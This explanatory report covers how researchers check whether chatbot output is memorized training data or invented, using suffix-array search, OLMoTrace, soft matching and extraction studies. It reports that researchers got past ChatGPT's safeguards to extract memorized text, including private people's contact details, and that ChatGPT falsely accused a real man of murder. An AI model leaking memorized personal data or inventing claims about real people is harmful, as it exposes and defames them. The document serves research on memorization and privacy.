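# Did the Chatbot Remember It or Make It Up? How Recall of Training Data Is Verified

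## What recall means, and what else can produce the same text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing called the training data. Most of what they produce is new wording, but a model can also retain parts of its training data closely enough to reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorization. Verifying recall means finding out whether a particular piece of output came from a memorized text or has some other origin.

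Both kinds of output result from how developers train the models. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to its training data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that this objective does not specify what the model should do with text outside that data, and that a model that perfectly reproduced the data would, in a narrow sense, have met the objective. Models in practice reproduce some training text and generate some new text, and nothing in the output marks which is which.

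### Weights, context and the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorization for lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Chatbots often draw at random according to the probabilities instead, so the same question can get different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

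Two sources of information feed this loop. One is the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The weights do not hold documents the way a disk holds files. Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even the people who build a model usually cannot point to the weights that encode a given text. The other source is the context, which is everything the model can read while answering, including hidden instructions from the developer, the user's messages, web pages fetched by a search tool, and the model's own earlier output. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore quote this morning's newspaper even though the model was not trained on it.

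The probability that a model produces an exact continuation after a given prompt is its generation probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each computed after all the tokens before it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model generates a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which falls very quickly unless the model is nearly certain at every step. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage comes out in about 60% of attempts. If each has a probability of one half, it comes out about once in a quadrillion. Ordinary prose allows many reasonable next words, so a model normally won't reproduce a long passage exactly unless it has memorized it. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta has released for download, a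 short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. At each step, the book's next token had by far the highest probability.

### One false biography, five explanations

Most cases are harder to interpret than that one. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* quotes part of the answer, which introduced him as a man who "gained attention due to a tragic event" and described two sons, aged seven and ten, dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. The answer also included a 21-year prison sentence for murdering both boys and attempting to murder a third son, Euronews (2025) reported. The crimes never happened, but the answer correctly gave his home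 town and the number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), the Austrian privacy group noyb's announcement of a complaint about the case.

The model could have memorized the whole passage only if its training data included a document accusing Holmen of these crimes. Such a document is unlikely, though false rumours do get onto the web. The model might instead have memorized a report of another family's tragedy and put Holmen's name into it. The wording of the answer does not rule this out.

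ChatGPT could also have copied the true details from its context, without recalling them from training data, if Holmen had mentioned his family earlier in the conversation or a search tool had fetched a page about him. A fetched page is improbable because, according to noyb, ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people only after this incident. A screenshot of one answer does not show what else was in the context.

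Much of the wording is also predictable. "Tragic event" is stock newspaper language, and 21 years is the ordinary maximum prison term in Norway, so a model that has learned the general patterns of crime reporting could produce both without having stored any particular article. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of sequences that only repeat a phrase or count upwards. A model that has learned the pattern can complete such a sequence perfectly even if the sequence was never in its training data.

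A model can also assemble a sentence from facts it learned separately. It can learn from scattered mentions that a name goes with a town and that the same name goes with three sons, then combine them in a sentence that none of the source pages contains. The reports differ on how many details ChatGPT got right, and so on how much there is to explain. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* counts the children's ages among the correct details, while Silicon UK, describing the complaint, mentions only the age gap between two of the sons. Some of the correct details could be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and roughly one in eight families with three children has three boys. Exact ages would be much harder to guess. The Decoder, a technology news site, said it was unclear how the mixture of correct and false details came about.

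The remaining possibility is invention, usually called hallucination, which is the obvious explanation for the murders. It needs no special mechanism. The same loop that completes "once upon a" also completes a sentence about a man the model has little or no information about, and it fills the gap with whatever is probable.

Fluency, detail and confidence don't help distinguish these explanations, because the model produces text by the same procedure in every case. It can generate invented details, such as a pond or a date in December, as easily as real ones. A single answer can also have several origins. The one Holmen received appears to combine true facts, stock phrases and an invented crime.

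Lemley and Cooper saw a similar mixture in an experiment where they knew more about the training data. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which they knew from a lawsuit against Meta to be in the training data. The model continued in fluent, hard-boiled prose that was not Kadrey's. But it named the narrator James Stark, known to friends as Sandman Slim, and neither name was in the prompt. The model's weights had therefore retained some information about the book, but the output alone cannot show whether that information came from the novel or from reviews of it.

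### Four claims that are often run together

When people say that a chatbot "remembered" a text, they may mean any of four things:

1. The text exists somewhere outside the chatbot.
2. The text was in the model's training data.
3. The model memorized the text.
4. The memorized text caused this particular output.

Existence is the easiest to establish, since finding the text is enough. Membership, the usual term for a text's presence in the training data, needs evidence that the text, or a near-copy within a stated tolerance, was in the collection used to train a specific model. Being on the public web is not enough. *Like Company v Google*, a case pending at the EU's Court of Justice, shows that a text can exist without evidence of membership. It concerns news articles that undoubtedly exist and a chatbot whose answers drew on news from the web. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General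 Szpunar*, his formal advice to the court, concludes that nothing supports the assumption that the publisher's articles were used to train Google's models. He presumes that the chatbot retrieved the articles into its context and used them to answer questions. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a legal commentary, had already called the link between the facts of the case and AI training "spurious at best".

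A text's membership in the training data does not prove that a model memorized it, because a model does not retain everything it trains on. Even exact reproduction of a training text is not enough. Prashanth and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. They collected every training sequence for which a model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then separated out sequences that only repeated or counted, because a model can rebuild these from a general pattern. Most of the remaining sequences appeared at least six times in the training data, including software licences and religious texts. Sequences in neither group made up 4.49% of those reproduced by the smallest model and 11.34% of those reproduced by the largest.

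Definitions of memorization vary, and the choice of definition affects how much memorization is counted. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, collects around ten. Some require an exact continuation of a passage from the training data, and others accept a close variant. One, counterfactual memorization, compares a model that trained on the text with a model that did not. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition for lawyers is that someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. From here on, this report uses a definition close to the one in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), in which a model has memorized a training text when its weights encode that text, so that the model gives it a higher probability than the general predictability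 of the wording would explain. Published estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences are averages from particular test procedures, models and datasets, as Lemley and Cooper caution, and do not carry over to other models.

To say that memory caused a particular output, one must also rule out the context as its source. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized *Harry Potter*, but a chatbot that is given the book's first line and told to repeat it is only copying. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about this distinction. Given the opening of a Times investigation of the taxi trade, GPT-4 continued it almost word for word for several paragraphs, including an official's quoted remark and the number of drivers in bankruptcy, with small errors such as "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs". OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the prompts. When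 a prompt is short and ordinary, such as the opening of a news story, it does not contain the rest of the text, and Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the missing information is in the model. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the newspaper, if one measures it in exactly the right way, but the instructions for measuring it would have to contain the entire article.

Another defence appeals to randomness. Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge at the *Like Company* hearing asked Google's lawyers about the risk of textual memorization, one of them answered that the model "constructs text probabilistically" from learned patterns and does not retrieve stored passages. That is true of everything a language model outputs, including 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, so it can't be used to distinguish memorized text from new text. His other point, that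 there was no evidence of this model reproducing specific articles, is directly relevant to memorization.

The four claims build on one another, because a model can only have memorized a text that was in its training data. But investigators often have to reason in the opposite direction, because the training data is secret and they have only the output. In the procedure Cooper and colleagues set out, the investigator first measures the generation probability. If it is too high for predictability to explain, the investigator may infer that the model memorized the text, and therefore that the text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that it is right to speak of extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a memorized text in its output, only after these steps.

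### Errors in both directions

A false positive is a text that a test wrongly identifies as memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a novel and a chatbot's output that both contain "two cups on the table". The chatbot may have memorized the novel, but any competent writer of English might produce those five words, so researchers usually require much longer matches.

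A false negative is a memorized text that the test misses. False negatives are common, so failure to reproduce a text does not show that it was absent from training. Llama was trained on *Sandman Slim* but did not reproduce it. The model may never have memorized the book's wording; Xiong and colleagues note that models seldom memorize text that is rarely duplicated in the training data. Or it may have memorized the wording, but the attempt failed to extract it. Lemley and Cooper found that, for many works, the same prompt can fail hundreds of times for one exact 50-token reproduction, and many of the failures are near-verbatim copies that a strict comparison rejects. The company behind a commercial chatbot may also filter memorized text out of the answer before the user sees it. For these reasons, the test that Cooper and colleagues propose can support a claim of memorization or no claim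 at all.

### Why the origin of a text matters

Whether the chatbot recalled the text or made it up affects what Holmen can ask for. European law gives people a right to know what data a company stores about them and to have errors corrected. If his home town and family are encoded in the weights, the company has something to disclose. The murder story may not be stored anywhere; heise online notes that a chatbot can produce false information about a person without holding it. noyb objects that blocking an answer leaves any underlying data in place, and that nobody can be sure the data is gone without retraining the whole model.

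More money depends on the answer in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper count over a hundred pending lawsuits about generative AI, and Lemley has represented defendants in some of them. If a model has memorized a work, the model itself may be an unlawful copy, whatever users do with it. Courts disagree about this. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal, while an English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that the Munich court has since ruled against the music generator Suno too, partly for reproducing works by memorizing them in its model.

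Weak evidence of recall spreads quickly. Cooper wrote the note on misconceptions after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about a paper whose headline figures are based on matches of only five words. Claims about how a company trained its model can also rest on weak evidence, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders have to argue from outputs. Someone who gets a chatbot to print what looks like an internal training document may have found a memorized text, but a model trained on thousands of corporate policies can also write a convincing new one.

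## Searching the training data of open models

A few developers publish their training data. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia and GPT-Neo models on a public collection called the Pile, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the training data for its OLMo models along with their weights. Anyone can search this data for a sentence. This is the most direct way to check whether the sentence was in a model's training data, because it doesn't rely on inference from the model's behavior.

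OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and reading through all of them for every query would be far too slow. Researchers therefore sort the text once in advance and search the sorted version.

### The suffix array

The usual tool for this is a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, illustrate the idea with the word "banana", which has six suffixes: "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". In alphabetical order they are:

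| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column, 6 4 2 1 5 3. The computer does not need to store the suffixes themselves, since each number is the position in the word where a suffix starts.

Every run of letters in a text is the beginning of one of its suffixes, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To find "ana", a program starts near the middle of the list, at row 3. That row, "anana", begins with "ana", but earlier rows may too. Row 2, "ana", also matches. Row 1, "a", comes before "ana" alphabetically, so the matches start at row 2. The program finds the last match in the same way, by checking row 5, "na", and then row 4, "banana". Both come after every suffix that begins with "ana", so the matches end at row 3.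 "Ana" therefore occurs twice in "banana", starting at letters 4 and 2.

This procedure is a binary search. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the length of the text adds only one step, and searching a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives the time to find a run of length L in a text of length N as proportional to L × log N. A naive scan takes time proportional to L × N.

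### From "banana" to trillions of tokens

For training data, the program joins all the documents into one long sequence, with a marker between them, and sorts tokens instead of letters. Jiacheng Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) did this in *Infini-gram* for four public collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. Their index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. It stays on disk, so searching it does not require an unusually large memory. Indexing a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine about two days. Counting the occurrences of an n-gram of any length then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Older tools stored a table of every n-gram with its count, which is practical only for short n-grams. For the same collection, a table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes, while the infini-gram index fills 10.

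Infini-gram looks up a phrase that the user supplies, but someone checking a chatbot's answer may not know which phrases to look up, because any part of the answer might match the training data. An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 different runs of tokens, and looking up each one would be slow even with an index. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 added to its public chat site in 2025, uses a faster method, described by Jiacheng Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) in *OLMoTrace*. For each position in the answer, the program searches for all the text from that position to the end. The training data almost never contains such a long run, but the failed search still ends at a particular place in the index's sorted list. One of the two entries next to that place must begin with the longest run of tokens from that position that appears anywhere in the training data.

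For example, in the "banana" list, a search for "bank" ends between row 4, "banana", and row 5, "na". "Banana" has the same first three letters as "bank", while "na" starts with a different letter, so the longest beginning of "bank" that occurs anywhere in "banana" is "ban". This takes one search instead of separate searches for "b", "ba", "ban" and "bank".

OLMoTrace keeps only what its developers call maximal matching spans. A span has to meet three conditions:

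1. It occurs word for word at least once in the training data.
2. It does not begin or end in the middle of a word, and it contains no full stop or line break except at its end.
3. It is not part of a longer span that meets the first two conditions.

There are usually too many matching spans to show, so OLMoTrace scores each one by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to a number equal to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, which is 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens. A span of five tokens that each make up 1% of the data scores one in ten billion. A span of three tokens that each make up a millionth of the data scores one in a quintillion, so it takes precedence despite being shorter. The developers first tried keeping the longest spans. When they switched to frequencies, the share of answers for which the first document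 shown was relevant rose from 57% to 64%, as judged by GPT-4o.

For each span it keeps, the program fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the answer. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. Almost all the work is reading from disk. Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts, and each of the 40 or so steps in a binary search needs two reads in every part, which makes about 960 reads for each token of the answer.

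### How long a match has to be

When a search covers trillions of tokens, almost any answer will contain some matching phrases. Liu, Min and colleagues measured how long such matches are in ordinary human writing. They took the Pile's test documents, removed from the rest of the dataset any document that overlapped heavily with them, and indexed the remaining 360 billion tokens. At the median position in the test documents, the six preceding tokens also occurred together in the index. Text by language models matched about as well as text by people. A six-token match is therefore no reason to suspect that a model is recalling its training data.

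Researchers who want to count memorized text need a length at which a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Many use 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a threshold that comes from Lee and colleagues' work on duplicates. They plotted how often a run of a given length appears more than once in the same collection. Repeats were common for runs of fewer than 10 tokens and much rarer for longer ones. When the researchers read through matches of 25 tokens, they found none that looked accidental, and they doubled that length to leave a large margin for error.

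In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached the same number with a different test. They took news articles written after RedPajama, the largest collection of training data in that part of their study, was created, and measured how much wording the articles shared with text elsewhere. Apart from direct quotations, no shared run was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this too, to 50.

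Both tests support 50 tokens as a cautious limit for prose, but neither shows that 49 would be too few. Nasr and colleagues call their choice "somewhat arbitrary", though they report that comparisons between models were much the same at other lengths. The exception for quotations matters because two articles that quote the same speech can share far more than 25 tokens even if neither writer has seen the other's work. A long match shows that copying took place, but both texts may have copied from a third.

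A 50-token minimum also excludes many things people would want to know about. A model could reproduce a phone number, a line of verse or a person's name and home town from memory, and the test would not count it because each is much shorter than 50 tokens.

Length is not enough on its own, because the repeating and counting sequences that Prashanth and colleagues set aside can also run to 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues therefore also required a match to have high entropy, a measure of how varied a sequence is. In its simplest form, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the distinct tokens, where p is each token's share of the sequence. Fifty copies of one token have an entropy of 0, while fifty different tokens have an entropy of 5.6, the maximum for that length. Twenty-five different numbers separated by commas come to 3.3, because half of the tokens are commas. An entropy filter can remove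 repetition and counting, but not predictable text in which every item is different. An alphabetical list of countries passes easily, and Nasr and colleagues include one among the texts they extracted from ChatGPT later in the same study.

### What the open models reproduced

Nasr and colleagues used these rules to measure how much training text nine open models reproduced. The models had between 1.3 and 7 billion weights, which is small by present standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For each model, the researchers drew hundreds of millions of five-token snippets from Wikipedia, used each as a prompt, and collected a billion tokens of output. They then searched the model's training data for every run of 50 tokens in that output. The prompts were too short for the model to have copied such a run from them.

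The share of output tokens that belonged to a match ranged from 0.16%, for the smallest GPT-Neo model, to 1.44%, for the larger of two models trained on RedPajama. This share does not measure how much of its training data a model has memorized, because a model that printed the same software licence thousands of times would score highly while revealing only one document. The researchers therefore also counted distinct 50-token sequences, and found between 365,479 and about 2.9 million per model.

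Those numbers were much higher than earlier ones. In 2021 a team that included some of the same researchers had confirmed about 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, whose training data is secret, by manually searching the web for candidate passages. The count could have been low because random prompts rarely bring out memorized text, or because they bring out plenty and nobody could check it all. Nasr and colleagues used the same prompting method with an automatic search and concluded that the second explanation was mostly right.

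The search covers only text that the model has generated. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text with the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo model, the search found more than 30 million distinct sequences, up from about 590,000. The researchers also knew of 5,010 training sequences that this model completed correctly when given the true beginning, but only 1,799 of them appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts. A complete index of the training data can therefore show whether a given piece of output was in it, but not what else the model has memorized.

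### What exact search misses

A suffix array finds only identical sequences of tokens, so a capital letter, a comma or an extra space can hide a match. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give a word different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it, so two passages that look the same on the page may differ in the index. Models with different tokenizers need separate indexes, so Liu, Min and colleagues built three versions of theirs.

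Small changes matter most when the test requires a long match. Suppose a model reproduces 99 tokens of a document and gets only the fiftieth wrong. The longest exact matches are then the 49 tokens on either side of the error, so a test that requires 50 matching tokens finds nothing. Such differences are common in real text. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a sentence about a move to California that differ only by a comma, and two flight advertisements that are identical except for the places, the months and the number of flights a week.

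Computer code shows how much this can affect a tool like OLMoTrace, since a programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with renamed code, OLMoTrace did well with fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. With fragments of more than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The renamed variables had split each fragment into short pieces that many other programs also contain.

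One remedy is soft search, which also accepts text that is close to the query. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, combine a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Their program gives each pair of words a similarity c, which is 1 for identical words, and combines the pairs into a score for the whole phrase:

similarity = 1 − log_β ( Σ (β^(1−c) − 1) + 1 ), with β = 10,000

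The score is always close to the similarity of the least similar pair of words, and each additional difference lowers it a little further. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Added or missing words also lower the score, but words such as "the" and "of" lower it only slightly.

The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the query, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any that the collection does not contain. If no document contains a given two-word opening, the program does not try third words after it. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of soft searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

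Exact search can miss many near matches. In FineWeb-Edu, an exact search for "olympics gold medalist" finds 838 occurrences but misses all 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", which differs by one letter.

Yoneda and colleagues also tested how many more leaks soft search finds. They checked whether 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, had leaked into FineWeb-Edu. They cut each question into overlapping runs of 10 tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the runs had a match. Exact search flagged 338 questions. Soft search flagged 36 more, an increase of about a tenth. The researchers read these 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks and 7 to be false alarms.

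Not all of the 29 would count as evidence of recall, either. In 18, the wording differed slightly, for example by a comma. The other 11 were the same exercise with different numbers. For example, a question about two numbers whose sum is 25 matched a page about two numbers whose sum is 139. Matches like these are a problem for a benchmark, because a model could have learned the method from the page, but they are poor evidence that a model remembered a particular text.

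Soft search can also treat a different fact as a near match. For the query "olympics gold medalist", "olympics silver medalist" scored 85% and "olympic gold medallist" scored 82%, although only the second means the same as the query. The method also has difficulty with paraphrase because it compares single words. It does not match "U.S." with "United States", and a sentence that expresses the same idea in a different order is even harder to match.

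### From "found" to "recalled"

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three grounds for linking a chatbot's output to a document: the two are similar, the document had a causal influence on the model, or the developer used the document. Finding part of an answer word for word in a search of the complete training data can establish similarity and use, but it does not establish causal influence, which a claim of recall requires.

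OLMoTrace's developers warn that the documents it displays "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as citations that support it. They chose to search for matching text partly because influence functions, which estimate a document's effect on a model, take too much computation for trillions of tokens. They assume that documents with matching text are likely to have had some influence. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a different method for finding source documents, similarly warns that a high-ranking document is not definitive evidence of what caused an output. Barez and colleagues are less careful. They call OLMoTrace a tool for finding content that a model "may have memorised", but a few paragraphs later they describe its matches in a Chinese story about a princess and a fox as the story's memorized origins.

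Short matches are the weakest evidence. ChatGPT produced the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which also occurs in one of the collections Nasr and colleagues searched, but they doubt that ChatGPT produced it because it was in that collection. OLMoTrace often displays matches that are not much longer, and many of the documents it finds have little to do with the answer. Even with OLMoTrace's final settings, GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document relevant in only 63% of the test conversations. In the other 37%, that document shared some wording with the answer but was not on the right topic.

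Another problem is that common phrases have many sources. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase from that story, but most likely learned it from many texts, such as reviews, film quotations and other fan fiction. OLMoTrace displays at most ten documents per span, so for a phrase that occurs ten thousand times, it shows only a random sample. Long passages can have many sources too. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that occurs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. A model that reproduces this sentence has almost certainly memorized it, but it makes little sense to ask which copy it learned the sentence from.

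Some matches can be explained without memorization. In another of Ai2's examples, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution in the training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. Anyone who does this calculation in standard notation will write nearly the same line, so the match is equally consistent with the model having memorized the line or having learned to calculate.

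An answer can also consist largely of text that matches the training data without having any one document as its source. Barez and colleagues show a short biography of the singer Celine Dion in which OLMoTrace marks several separate spans that occur in the training data, including one about her birthplace and another about the Eurovision Song Contest. They point out that the matches do not explain how the model combined information from several sources. If the model had combined Dion's true birthplace with another singer's prize, a search could still have found every piece.

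A match is good evidence of recall when it is long, its wording is hard to predict, and the text was not in the model's context. By design, the matches in Nasr and colleagues' experiment were long and the text was not in the context. In most cases, the wording was also hard to predict. A highlighted phrase in an ordinary chat often meets none of these conditions.

### Do word counts reveal invented answers?

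A search can also count how often words occur in the training data. These counts might help detect made-up answers, since a model may be more likely to make up an answer when the words in the question are rare or absent in its training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this with two models trained on RedPajama. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama and had the models answer questions from three public question sets. For every question and answer, they counted how often its n-grams occurred in the index. To avoid missing matches, they searched for key phrases with several variants of capitalization and spacing. They treated an answer as hallucinated if it did not match the reference answer.

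The counts were a weak signal of whether an answer was correct. The researchers evaluated each count by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The frequency of the words in the question reached about 0.6 for general-knowledge questions and had no measurable predictive value for questions about a passage supplied in the prompt. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were consistently better predictors. Answers that were very common in the training data were often wrong.

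Counts were more useful when combined with those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate correct from invented answers, using equal numbers of each. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, a small decision tree was right 77.3% of the time with the model's probabilities alone and 78.1% with the counts added. On NQ-Open, a harder set, adding the counts raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.7%. That second gain overstates the value of the counts, because a single cut-off on the model's probability had already reached 64.2%, and results on this set varied widely from run to run. Some of the benefit also came from a formatting fault. One tree used the counts to isolate a group of 57 wrong answers, and the examples the paper shows from that group consist only of "Q:", the label that introduces a question.

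The same study shows why a failed search is poor evidence that a model made something up. The 1.3 trillion tokens did not contain 44.4% of the 5-grams or 21.1% of the 4-grams in the NQ-Open questions. Many of the missing phrases were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". If a search of the full training data finds no match for a sentence, the model did not copy that exact sentence, but it may still have learned the fact from a document with different wording.

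## Checking closed chatbots against substitute texts

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it for a sentence. They can instead search a substitute corpus, a collection of text that probably overlaps with the training data. This can be the part of the web a search engine covers, a large download of web pages, or a single book the chatbot may have memorized. If a long, unpredictable passage of the chatbot's output also appears in the substitute, the model probably trained on a copy of it. This is still an inference, because the search shows only that the text exists.

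### Searching the web by hand

Early work relied on Google searches. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released without its training data. They gave the model short snippets of web text, collected what it wrote next, and picked out passages it might have memorized. Four of the authors reviewed these candidates by hand. According to a later study by Nasr and colleagues, a candidate counted as memorized if a Google search found the same string on the public web.

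Searching Google for a model's output assumes that Google has indexed whatever the model memorized. That was reasonable for GPT-2, because OpenAI built its training data by following links that people posted on Reddit. But the checking was slow. The roughly 600 passages that the team confirmed amount to about 0.00001% of the training data, and the team acknowledged that the model had probably memorized much more.

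### Nine terabytes in place of the training data

Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They downloaded four public collections, about nine terabytes of text in total, that other developers had assembled for training language models: the Pile (400 gigabytes), RefinedWeb (1,080), RedPajama (2,240) and Dolma (5,600). The suffix array took up 45 terabytes, so they had to split it into 32 parts and load one at a time. Building it and running every search in the study took one large machine three weeks. They used the same rule for a match as for open models, 50 identical tokens with high entropy.

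They began with models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data is secret, and found matching text in the output of all of them. In a billion tokens of output from one of these models, GPT-2, the program found 165,628 distinct 50-token sequences that also occurred in the nine terabytes, far more than the earlier team had confirmed by hand.

Comparing models this way is harder. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are similar in size and ability, yet Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct matches. Mistral may have memorized more, or the substitute corpus may resemble Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of corpus could explain such a large difference. The corpus supports their view because it includes RefinedWeb, part of Falcon's training data, which should have helped the search find Falcon's memorized text.

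ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at first seemed to have memorized very little. When the researchers gave it snippets to continue, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were part of passages that matched the corpus, less than for the smallest model in the study. They then found a way past its safeguards and, for about $200 in fees, extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched the corpus word for word. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included the whole of "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, private individuals' contact details, and a bitcoin address. A bitcoin address is short, but it is a random string, so a match is still strong evidence of memorization.

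The researchers did not recognize this text as training data at first. In a footnote, they say that several other people independently found the same strange behavior in early August 2023, about a month after they did, and "like us initially" did not realize that the model was reproducing its training data. Much of ChatGPT's output in this state was nonsense, with memorized passages mixed in. These specialists mistook real recall for a malfunction, whereas the usual mistake with chatbots is to take fluent invention for recall.

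The corpus also helped separate real personal details from invented ones. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for anything that looked like a phone number, an address or other personal information, then searched for each item in the corpus. Of the outputs with such an item, 85.8% had one that was in the corpus. The other 14.2% may contain invented details, or real ones from pages the corpus lacks.

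A further experiment tested whether ChatGPT would repeat the 1,000 longest passages it had already revealed. The researchers gave it each passage without the last 50 tokens and let it continue. It produced the exact ending in only 3.5% of cases. A closely related GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had not trained to hold conversations did so in 75% of cases. Most of the chatbot's failures were therefore false negatives. The agreement between the two models also suggests that both learned these passages in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before OpenAI trained them for different uses.

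The total amount that ChatGPT memorized is much less certain. A statistical estimate from the 10,000 passages gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues think the real number is probably in the hundreds of millions, but this assumes that further queries to ChatGPT would keep producing new memorized text at about the same rate as queries to GPT-Neo did.

### What the substitute corpus missed

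Searching a substitute corpus can find more memorized text than the corpus's size suggests. Memorized texts tend to have many copies, and any large collection of web pages is likely to include at least one. But even a nine-terabyte corpus missed some memorized text.

Nasr and colleagues measured the shortfall in two ways and got very different results. First, they repeated the search with smaller samples of the corpus. A 200-gigabyte sample would have found slightly under 20% of the matches. They used the growth in matches with sample size to predict that doubling the full corpus would add only about 20% more matches, and concluded that the corpus was nearly large enough.

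Then they checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand, cutting each into pieces of 50 tokens and searching Google for every piece. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70. The search of the nine terabytes had therefore missed at least 80 of the 150, more than half.

One reason for the disagreement is that the prediction assumed any added text would be similar to the text already in the corpus. That assumption seems to matter, because almost everything matched in the two terabytes of RedPajama was also in one of the other collections, so adding more of the same kind of text would not have helped much. The program also followed a stricter rule than the people searching Google, who accepted nearly identical passages. It counted an output only if exact 50-token matches covered at least 80% of it. The totals do not show how much of the gap comes from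 missing text and how much from the stricter rule.

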